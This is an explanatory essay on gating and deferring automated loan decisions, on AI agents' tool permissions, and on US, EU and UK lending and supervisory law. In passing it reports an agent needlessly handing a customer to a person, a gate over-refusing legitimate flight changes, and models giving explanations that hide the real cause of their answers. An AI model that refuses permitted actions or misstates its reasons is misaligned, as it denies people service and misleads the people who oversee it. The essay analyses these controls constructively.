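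When the developers' reconstruction of the PolicyGuard verifier was not limited to a local model, its task success did not differ significantly from that of the gates, but it increased the average running time per conversation by 74%, from 21.3 to 37.1 seconds. The gates took about three millionths of a second per decision.

Three employees of Corners wrote *NOMOS*. The company has published the rules that the gate enforced but is keeping the compiler and the gate software private. None of the paper's tests involved lending. *MortarBench* (2026) could supply some of the material for a lending test, because it generates synthetic mortgage files with known correct answers. But its tasks are questions about documents, so someone would have to add tools that record decisions.

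These gates wouldn't solve the old loan system's main problem. They accept any structured value that a tool returns, so they would treat the $6,000 default as an ordinary income figure. Even if the lender stopped filling in missing values, the result would depend on how it wrote the rule. *NOMOS* distinguishes a prohibition, which blocks a call while a condition is true, from a precondition, which blocks it until a condition is true. If income is missing, a prohibition on loans with a ratio above 40% lets the loan through because nothing shows that the ratio is too high, whereas a precondition that the ratio be shown to be 40% or less blocks it.

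### Designing the refusal in

A lender that builds a new system can avoid these problems by changing what the software is able to record. It can start by replacing the plain income number with a type that has three forms:

```
income = Verified(amount, source, date)
       | Stated(amount)
       | Missing(reason)
```

The vertical bar means "or". In a programming language that checks types strictly, any code that uses income has to handle all three cases. If a programmer forgets the missing-income case, the error appears before the software runs.

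Mortgage lenders already have a similar system in Fannie Mae's *DU Validation Service* (2025), which compares the income a lender enters with an electronic report from a vendor. The result is "validated", "not validated" or "unable to validate", and in the last two cases the lender gets a message listing the documents it needs. According to Fannie Mae, newer messages also distinguish reports the system used, those it received but didn't use, and those it expected but never received. However, the underwriting recommendation uses the lender's figure whatever the validation result. A lender that copied only the validation labels would know that the $6,000 was unverified but could still approve the loan, so its gate also has to check the label.

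The lender can then give the agent tools that cannot express a forbidden action. In the earlier example, the agent could call `record_approval` with any amount, rate and term, and the gate had to catch the bad combinations. The lender could replace that tool with `accept_offer(offer_id)` and have separate code create the offers, using only verified figures and staying within the cap. The agent couldn't record $12,000 over 36 months for this applicant because no such offer would exist. The check would now run before the agent chooses. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) explains that the interface determines which facts and next steps an agent can see, so the tool should also return the reasons the offers are limited and the documents that might change them.

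The decision field needs more than two values as well:

| State | What the system may do | Who acts next |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | Request records | Software |
| Waiting | Ask for the missing item | A named employee or the applicant, by a set date |
| Offer ready | Show the offers | Applicant |
| Approved | Pay out the loan | Software |
| Declined | Send a notice with reasons | Software |

The payment program acts only on "approved" and the letter program only on "declined", so a waiting case can't trigger either or delay anyone else's loan.

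Automated lending systems have long been able to leave a loan undecided. The contents list of Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* names four recommendations from the Desktop Underwriter software: Approve/Eligible, Approve/Ineligible, Refer with Caution and Out of Scope. *Out of Scope Recommendations*, a mortgage website's copy of a Fannie Mae text from 2009, says that Out of Scope means the software can't underwrite the loan and a person must.

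Every waiting case also needs a way to be resolved. In one of the airline conversations recorded in *NOMOS*, a customer confirmed a booking, but the agent's first attempt to make it failed because of a formatting error. When the agent tried again, the gate blocked it because each confirmation covered only one attempt. The agent could have asked the customer to confirm again, but instead it apologised and transferred them to a person. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to track what agents do, reports that most systems concentrate on detecting or blocking unsafe behaviour, and that recovery remains a challenge. In the new loan system, the reason for waiting would come with an instruction, such as "ask for last month's payslip".

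In the new system, when the payroll service times out on the $12,000 application, the software records the income as `Missing("payroll service timed out")` and moves the case to "waiting". It tries the service again and asks the applicant for a payslip. A clerk becomes responsible for the case, with a due date that leaves time to meet the legal deadline for notifying the applicant. When the payslip arrives, the clerk confirms the income of $5,000, and the software creates two offers within the cap, $9,030 over 36 months or $12,000 over 60 months. If the applicant wants neither, the case goes to a loan officer, who can look for overtime pay or decline the application.

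*Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (Richardson, Meyers and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of using language models to accept, reject or refer synthetic insurance applications from small businesses. The design that checked whether decisive facts were missing did best, with the largest gains on applications with missing information or rules that took several steps. It also searched documents better and used outside data, so the check may not explain all of the improvement.

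Under the new design, staff must handle applications that the old one let through with a default income. If the form used to fill in income for 8% of 10,000 monthly applications, 800 a month would now wait for staff. At half an hour each, they would take 400 hours, enough for two or three full-time employees. The lender could reduce this work by making the payroll connection more reliable, which it had little reason to do while the default kept applications moving.

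### When the lender can't rebuild

Most lenders can reasonably reply that they can't replace a working loan system to get better data types. Other programs depend on its fields, and an outside vendor may own the code. Unlike these lenders, See Clearly's developer was working on new software and built in hard stops almost from the start. The developer writes that refusal is easy to install "when there's nothing yet to refuse", and doesn't yet know whether it can be added to an old system. Richardson and colleagues also warn that workflows like theirs depend on how well older platforms can supply reliable inputs.

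The reply is right about the core system, but the lender can build much of the new design outside it. It can store the source of each figure in a separate table and hold incomplete applications in an outside queue, so that the old system never receives a blank. The lender would still have to close the other routes into the old system, such as batch uploads from dealers. The extra software would also raise the $400,000 cost in the earlier break-even example, so a small lender might do better to have a person check every file with a missing figure.

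*Adapting the Interface, Not the Model* (Xu, Wen and Li, 2026) shows that changes around an existing system can improve its performance. Xu, Wen and Li added a layer between agents and eight test environments without changing the models or the environments. The layer clarified the rules for tools, suggested procedures, blocked invalid actions with an explanation and intervened when an agent got stuck. It improved results in 132 of 144 combinations of model and environment. The tests measured task completion, not compliance, and the headline results don't separate the effect of blocking from that of the other changes.

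**Replaying past cases.** The lender can run a proposed gate on last year's applications before it affects anyone. Xu and colleagues replayed recorded runs to check each change to their layer, then kept the change only if it improved accuracy on a batch of training tasks. A lender could look for rules that would have blocked many loans that borrowers went on to repay. It should check each product separately, since the faulty telecom rule was harmful for one tool and useful for another. It should also set its alarm threshold below the 90% used in *NOMOS*, because that threshold didn't flag an airline rule that refused five of the six bookings in successful tasks. The airline rule mostly enforced a strict reading of customer confirmation, but a lender would want someone to review a rule that refused so many valid cases.

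Old records contain the old defaults, so a replay can make a gate look better than it is. The lender first has to find these defaults. If 800 of 10,000 records show an income of exactly $6,000, many of the 800 are probably defaults, although some applicants round their income to that figure. The payroll service's error logs would help to distinguish defaults from rounded incomes. If the logs no longer exist, the lender should label those incomes as unknown.

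**Running the gate silently.** The lender can next run the gate on live applications and record what it would have done, without blocking anything. *POLAR* (2026), which checks whether an agent's action can be undone, can use its verdict to veto a call, ask for consent or only write a log entry. A silent run shows how often data is currently missing and how many cases the gate would send to staff. If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen applications and find no false refusals, the true rate is probably below 1% (a standard approximation for the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of applications checked).

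Silent running doesn't show whether a real block would stall later steps or how applicants would respond to a request for documents. It also lets forbidden loans through, so the lender should keep the silent period short. If the law sets the limit, the lender should also have a person review flagged cases before payment.

The lender also has to decide what happens if the gate crashes. *Reason Less, Verify More* allows the call in that case, to avoid adding false refusals. This is reasonable when staff can easily reverse the step. Before a payment, the gate should fail closed and put the loan in the waiting queue.

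**A lender can start with actions that are hard to reverse.** Staff can correct a recorded approval before anyone hears about it, but may never recover $12,000 that has left the bank. A payment gate is also a practical first step because every loan passes through it, including those that staff entered by hand. But it acts late, when the applicant may already have a signed agreement, so the lender should add a gate on approvals once the payment gate works.

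How hard an action is to reverse should determine which gates come first, but it isn't a good reason to refuse the action. In its airline test, *POLAR* most often blocked flight changes and cancellations because it couldn't find a complete way to undo them. Customers often have good reasons to request these. *POLAR* suggests that refusals of legitimate requests may explain the lower scores in its retail test, but its data can't show how many refusals were wrong. A loan payment is just as hard to undo, but most approved applicants should receive it.

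A lender that puts its first gate on payments protects its own money before it protects applicants. The person who earns $9,000 but whose record shows $6,000 could still get an automatic decline letter that night. Early in the project, the lender could prevent this by holding any decline that depends on a default value until someone checks the real figure.

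## What lending law and bank supervisors require

A lender that declines someone because of an income figure its own form filled in has a legal problem as well as an unreliable record. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, govern how lenders handle applications and explain declines. They let a lender choose whether to use a rule, a model or a person, but the lender must give the real reasons for a decline on time.

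### Reasons for a decline

Regulation B gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant whether it has approved the loan, made a counteroffer or declined. A lender that declines must give the specific principal reasons or explain that the applicant can ask for them. It can't just cite its internal policy or a failing credit score.

The official commentary on the regulation requires a lender that automatically rejects anyone with a certain factor in their record, such as a bankruptcy, to name that factor in the notice. For the $12,000 loan, the factor is the debt ratio, and the regulation's sample form has a suitable phrase for it, "excessive obligations in relation to income". A gate makes the factor easy to identify because it records DTI-40 as the reason for the block.

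The commentary also says that if an applicant's score falls in a review band, neither passing nor failing, and a person then declines the loan, the reasons given must come from both the score and the person's assessment. If the score passed but a person declined the loan, the reasons must come from the person's assessment. A lender that divides cases among rules, models and people therefore has to record which of them led to each decline.

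The notice doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. If the gate assessed the roofer on winter pay of $2,000 a month, the phrase from the sample form would probably satisfy Regulation B without revealing that figure. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that relied on a credit report to name the agency that supplied it and explain how to dispute errors. This wouldn't help the roofer, because the mistake isn't in the credit report.

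Regulation B also limits how a rule can define income. A lender can't exclude or discount earnings because they come from part-time work or a pension, although it can consider their amount and how likely they are to continue. A rule that counted only full-time wages would break the law in the same way for every part-time worker.

### Deadlines for the $12,000 loan

When the gate blocks an approval, the case can stay undecided for only a few weeks, because the block doesn't extend the lender's 30-day deadline for notifying the applicant of a decision. If the lender receives the applicant's last document on 1 March and the gate blocks the approval on 2 March, the lender must still notify the applicant by 31 March.

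A clerk might find the missing overtime pay in that time, and the lender could then approve the loan. Otherwise, the lender could decline or make a counteroffer, such as $9,030 over 36 months or $12,000 over 60. If it made the counteroffer on 10 March and the applicant didn't accept, it would have to send an adverse action notice within 90 days, by 8 June. It could avoid sending that separate notice by including in the counteroffer its reasons for turning down the original request.

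The rules differ if the gate deferred the case because income was missing. When an application lacks something the applicant can supply, the lender has 30 days to decide the case or send a written notice of incompleteness. In the notice, the lender must name the missing item, set a reasonable deadline and warn that it will otherwise stop considering the application. A message that the case is "under review" would not be enough. If the applicant doesn't reply in time, the lender has no further obligations.

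The lender must also use reasonable diligence to collect the information it normally considers. If the payroll service timed out and the software never retried the request, the lender would have trouble blaming the applicant for the missing information.

### Finding the reasons in a score

A statistical model makes it harder to say why an applicant failed. The commentary accepts more than one method for scorecards. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. These invented figures show how the choice can matter:

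| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average for all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of card limits in use | 10 | 30 | 20 | 38 | 28 |
| Late payments | 40 | 55 | 15 | 70 | 30 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 22 | 2 | 27 | 7 |

The main reason is card use under the first method and late payments under the second. A lender that listed both would give the same two reasons with either method. A neural network makes this harder because the effect of one fact can depend on all the others, so the lender has to choose how to separate their effects.

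The reasons a language model writes may be clear but wrong. In experiments published in 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues changed models' answers by adding a bias to the prompt, and the models' explanations didn't mention it. Regulation B requires the stated reasons to reflect the factors the lender actually considered, so a lender can't assume that a model's explanation meets the requirement. If a gate caused the decline, the lender can take the reason from the gate's record and use the model only to word the letter.

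Better Markets (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argues that lenders shouldn't use an AI system for underwriting unless they can prove before deployment that it produces specific and accurate reasons for declines. It cites a finding by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, that some banks couldn't explain their AI credit models' declines as the law requires. In 2023 the CFPB had warned lenders not to pick reasons from the regulation's sample form if those weren't the real reasons. It has since withdrawn that guidance, but Better Markets points out that the withdrawal didn't change the statute.

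### Unequal results after July 2026

A lender can apply the same rule to everyone and still turn down one group much more often. For decades, lenders could be liable under Regulation B for this effect, known as disparate impact, even if they didn't intend to discriminate. The National Consumer Law Center traces the regulation's "effects test" to 1977. Under that test, a lender could defend a practice with unequal effects by showing that it met a legitimate business need and that no less harmful practice would meet that need as well.

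The test applied to fixed rules as well as models. The old commentary gave the example of a minimum income for an overdraft, which might exclude women and minority applicants at a higher rate than others. The lender could probably keep the minimum if there was a demonstrable relationship between it and creditworthiness.

The CFPB removed the test in a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, which took effect on 21 July 2026. According to Husch Blackwell (2026), a law firm, the rule states that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability. Intentional discrimination is still illegal. The CFPB adopted the rule as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of which opposed it.

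Courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of ECOA, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). But ECOA protects lenders that follow a CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A borrower might therefore convince a court that the CFPB misread ECOA and still recover nothing for a loan declined while the rule was in force.

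Other laws still apply. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict anti-discrimination rules. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the federal Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. The Act covers loans to repair a home as well as to buy one. If the applicant wanted the $12,000 for a new roof, the lender could still face a federal disparate-impact claim that it wouldn't face if the money were for a car.

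In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million in a case that involved both a learned score and a fixed rule. Better Markets explains that Earnest's underwriting model used the average default rate at each applicant's college, which penalised graduates of historically Black colleges, including some with strong credit scores. The state also objected to a rule that automatically rejected applicants because of their immigration status, so replacing the model with fixed rules would not have solved Earnest's problem.

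Better Markets wants Congress to write disparate-impact liability into ECOA, because a model can discriminate through facts that look neutral. Cases like Alcarva's support this argument. There, a neural network widened the gap in approvals between ethnic groups without using ethnicity. In most states, though, a US lender that finds such a gap in its personal loans now has less legal reason to close it than in 2025.

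### Bank supervision by type of technology

Separately from fair-lending law, bank supervisors examine whether a bank understands and controls the systems it uses. From 2011, US regulators had guidance on how banks should test and monitor models. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin dated 17 April, replaced it. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and calls its version SR 26-2.

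The new guidance treats the three parts of an automated loan system differently:

- **The statistical credit model is covered.** The guidance describes how a bank should develop, validate and monitor it.
- **A simple gate is not covered.** The definition of a model excludes arithmetic and "deterministic rule-based processes" that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them.
- **A language model or agent is not covered either.** The regulators consider generative and agentic AI too new and too fast-changing, and plan to ask for public comments on them.

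The 40% cap might fall within the guidance if the bank chose 40% by analysing past defaults, because the rule would then have a statistical basis even though the code only compares two numbers. A cautious bank would keep that analysis and check periodically that it still holds.

The guidance also withdrew the 1997 advice on credit scoring that the OCC's *Installment Lending* handbook still refers examiners to. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is only advisory, even for credit models, because the OCC states that it won't criticise a bank for not complying.

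Better Markets objects that regulators left out the systems they understand least, even though the 2011 guidance treated novelty and complexity as reasons for more care. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, replies that leaving these systems out doesn't remove fair-lending law or the duty to explain loan denials, so a generative AI system that decides loans is "not less regulated today than it was last week."

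FINOS is right about the law, but validating a model can reveal problems earlier than Regulation B's requirement to give reasons. A bank that validates a model before using it might discover that the model can't produce accurate reasons for its decisions. Regulation B requires those reasons only after the bank has declined someone, and the applicant can't easily tell whether they are accurate.

### Bank supervision by consequence

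The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general, so the bulletin covers ordinary AI loan agents. The accompanying framework for bank examiners (OCC, 2026) applies mainly to generative and agentic AI. According to a footnote, the agency wrote the framework with AI assistance, and a person reviewed and approved it.

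Under the framework, a bank's controls could get stricter as the possible harm from a failure increases. The classification depends on the consequences, how much authority the bank has given the system and how closely people oversee it, not on how advanced the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts.

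This approach suits loans better than dividing systems by type of software, because a fixed program that pays out $12,000 without review can do more damage than a language model that summarises the application. The approach also prevents a lender from getting lighter scrutiny just by replacing its model with rules.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the framework's suggestions on limits and human control. Before deployment, a bank may document which actions an agent can take, who can start it, which data and systems it can reach, and when a person must review or suspend it. A lender could enforce much of this list with fixed rules, for example by letting the agent propose loans but not pay them out.

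The framework distinguishes two kinds of human control. With a human in the loop, someone reviews and approves an action before it happens. With a human on the loop, someone monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. The choice may depend on how easily the bank can reverse the action and how many cases it handles. An employee monitoring 10,000 applications a month on a dashboard may have no practical chance of noticing a bad loan, even with the authority to stop it.

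Almost all of the framework is worded as what a bank "may" or "could" do, and Morrison Foerster stresses that it creates no new requirements or supervisory expectations. The framework could still influence banks, because few would want to tell an examiner that they have no written record of what their agent is allowed to do.

Better Markets criticised the framework on 23 November, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The group said the framework doesn't address AI models that reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for risk, and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

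The framework's compliance component partly answers the first complaint. Morrison Foerster summarises it as stating that AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations and may make outcomes harder to explain. But that is true of every law a bank has to follow, and it gives an examiner little help in deciding whether a particular decline was fair. An examiner would learn more by checking whether the reasons in the letters for 50 declined applications match the records.

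The complaint about boards seems too strong, because the framework discusses their role in governance and suggests that banks name accountable executives. But this is only a suggestion, and Better Markets wants a clear statement of responsibility. The third complaint has some basis. The OCC tells examiners that banks needn't define a separate appetite for AI risk, but under the governance component, as Morrison Foerster summarises it, the board and senior management might set one.

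### A right to a person in the European Union

European law gives people a stronger claim to human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. One example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A lender can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the applicant explicitly consents or if a law authorises them. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the applicant reach a person, give their side and contest the result.

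Article 22 applies in the same way to fixed rules and trained models. If software automatically declined every application the 40% gate blocked, the applicants would have the same rights as people rejected by a neural network. Article 22 wouldn't normally apply if the gate sent the case to an officer who really decided it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union made these rules harder to avoid in its December 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA scored how likely a person was to repay, and a bank used the score when it rejected that person's loan application. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case, banks refused consumer loans almost every time the score was low.

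The court was worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone had made a decision, it would have had to explain a score it might not understand, while the bureau that produced the score would have had no duty to explain it. Under the ruling, a lender also can't use a clerk's signature to escape Article 22 if the clerk nearly always follows the score. The ruling has less bearing on a lender that treats the score as one fact among many, and the court didn't set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

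In February 2025 the same court ruled on what people must be told about such decisions. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that a complicated formula is not an adequate explanation. A company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, and it might do this by showing how different personal data would have changed the result. A lender that uses a gate can do this precisely. It could tell the $12,000 applicant that about $250 more of monthly income would have been enough, and the roofer that it had used a figure of $2,000.

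In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that companies could rely on the contract exception more easily. Consumer credit law, by contrast, has added protections for borrowers. A 2023 EU directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a right to human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of their data, even if the assessment is only partly automated. Borrowers can ask for an explanation and a review, but the directive doesn't guarantee a different decision.

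### Credit scoring under the AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness are high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. The EU has postponed the duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Developers will then have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and design the system to log its operation. Lenders that use such a system will have to assess its effects on people's rights, monitor it, keep its logs and assign trained staff to oversee it.

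The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it, but the Act doesn't require them to approve every loan. It also gives people affected by a high-risk system a right to an explanation of the system's part in the decision.

The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so the 40% gate on its own isn't an AI system. This gives a lender some reason to prefer fixed rules, but a lender that also used a credit model would gain little, because the model would still be high-risk and Article 22 would still cover an automatic decline by the gate.

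### Britain's rules and a test of explanations

The United Kingdom has loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a lender can usually make a fully automated decision without fitting it into one of the EU's three exceptions. It still has to tell the applicant about the decision and allow them to respond, contest it and reach a person. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as fully automated if it has no meaningful human involvement, so adding a reviewer who approves everything doesn't exempt it.

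The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates consumer lending, requires lenders to assess whether a borrower can afford the loan but sets no general debt ratio for personal loans. Its rules allow a lender to count savings if the customer clearly intends to repay from them. An officer could approve the roofer under this rule, while a gate based only on monthly income would not count the savings. Britain's Equality Act still prohibits indirect discrimination, which resembles the disparate-impact liability that the CFPB has removed.

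A right to an explanation helps only if people can use the explanation to find a mistake. *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) describes an online experiment in which the FCA tested this with credit card applications. Participants judged whether five algorithm-assisted decisions were correct. One was a correct acceptance and one a correct rejection. The other three used a wrong input, relied too much on one fact, or left out a relevant fact.

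The experiment randomly assigned people to one of four explanations:

| Explanation | What the participant saw |
|---|---|
| Data | The applicant's details, the averages for past applicants and the source of each detail |
| Features | Only the facts the algorithm used, with their importance and effect |
| Combined | The facts the algorithm used, with their importance, effect, averages and sources |
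| Combined with the rule | The same, plus the exact rule the algorithm applied |

The FCA planned for 2,215 people in each group, or 8,860 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference. It reported in the accompanying research note that the type of explanation significantly affected how well people judged the decisions, and that the effect varied with the type of error.

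This variation is plausible because the groups saw different information. Someone who sees only the facts an algorithm used can't easily notice that it left out an important one. In one case, the data explanation listed six details about a rejected applicant, including an income of £21,117, while the features explanation showed only four debt collection accounts.

The fourth explanation is the closest to a published gate, but exact rules aren't always clear. One rule accepted an applicant with fewer than 0.5 debt collection accounts and fewer than 0.5 late payments, where the lender could have written "none" for both. The participants were also judging invented applications, and people might look harder for a mistake in their own.

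### International advice on AI in finance

The Financial Stability Board consulted in 2026 on sound practices for financial firms that adopt AI. The practices would not bind lenders, but national supervisors could draw on them. Certavixx Technologies, a vendor, says the draft contains twelve practices organised around the life cycle of a system, and it supports the draft's treatment of AI agents' autonomy.

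Vendors' responses tend to favour what vendors could supply. Certavixx argues that an AI system should be checked by something structurally independent of it, and that supervisors would learn more from continuous evidence from live systems than from periodic reviews of documents. GOLDAi recommends keeping authority outside the model, which favours its own prototype. These may be good ideas, but before recommending them to everyone, supervisors should want evidence from banks that have tried them.

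Supervisors have also begun to doubt that having a person in the loop is an adequate safeguard. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board consider overall accountability more important. This fits the evidence that overloaded reviewers tend to follow the model. However, an accountable executive can't correct an individual loan decision, so executive accountability doesn't replace a borrower's right to reach someone who can.

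### What a lender must be able to show

When a gate blocks a loan, the lender needs to show which condition blocked it, what figures the gate used and where they came from. In the US, the lender must keep the application, the information used to assess it and any adverse action notice for 25 months after notifying a consumer of its decision. Regulation B doesn't specifically require the lender to keep old versions of its code, but it may need them to prove that the stated reason was the real one. The lender should also record why it defined income as it did, because a gate that uses an unlawful definition is unlawful even if it applies that definition consistently.

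A lender that uses a statistical model has to show how it picks the reasons for each decline. If the model uses age, Regulation B also requires the lender to have built it from data on past applicants using accepted statistical methods, and to revalidate it periodically. The regulation calls every other way of assessing applicants "judgmental" and allows only limited use of age in those assessments. A language model that weighs a loan file would probably fall into that group, so its operator should be able to show that an applicant's date of birth didn't affect the answer. Removing the date from the file would help, although a graduation year could still indicate the applicant's age.

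Lenders in Britain, and in US states that recognise disparate impact, should also be able to compare the results of both gates and models across groups.

A lender that defers a decision has to show when it received the application, what was missing or uncertain, and what it told the applicant before the deadline. If it relies on human review to stay outside Article 22, it also has to show that the reviewer had the authority and information to reach a different result. A high rate of agreement with the model doesn't prove that the reviewer lacked either, because the model may usually be right. The time spent on each case can be better evidence. If a reviewer closed a 40-page file after 20 seconds, the lender would struggle to convince a court that a person had made the decision.
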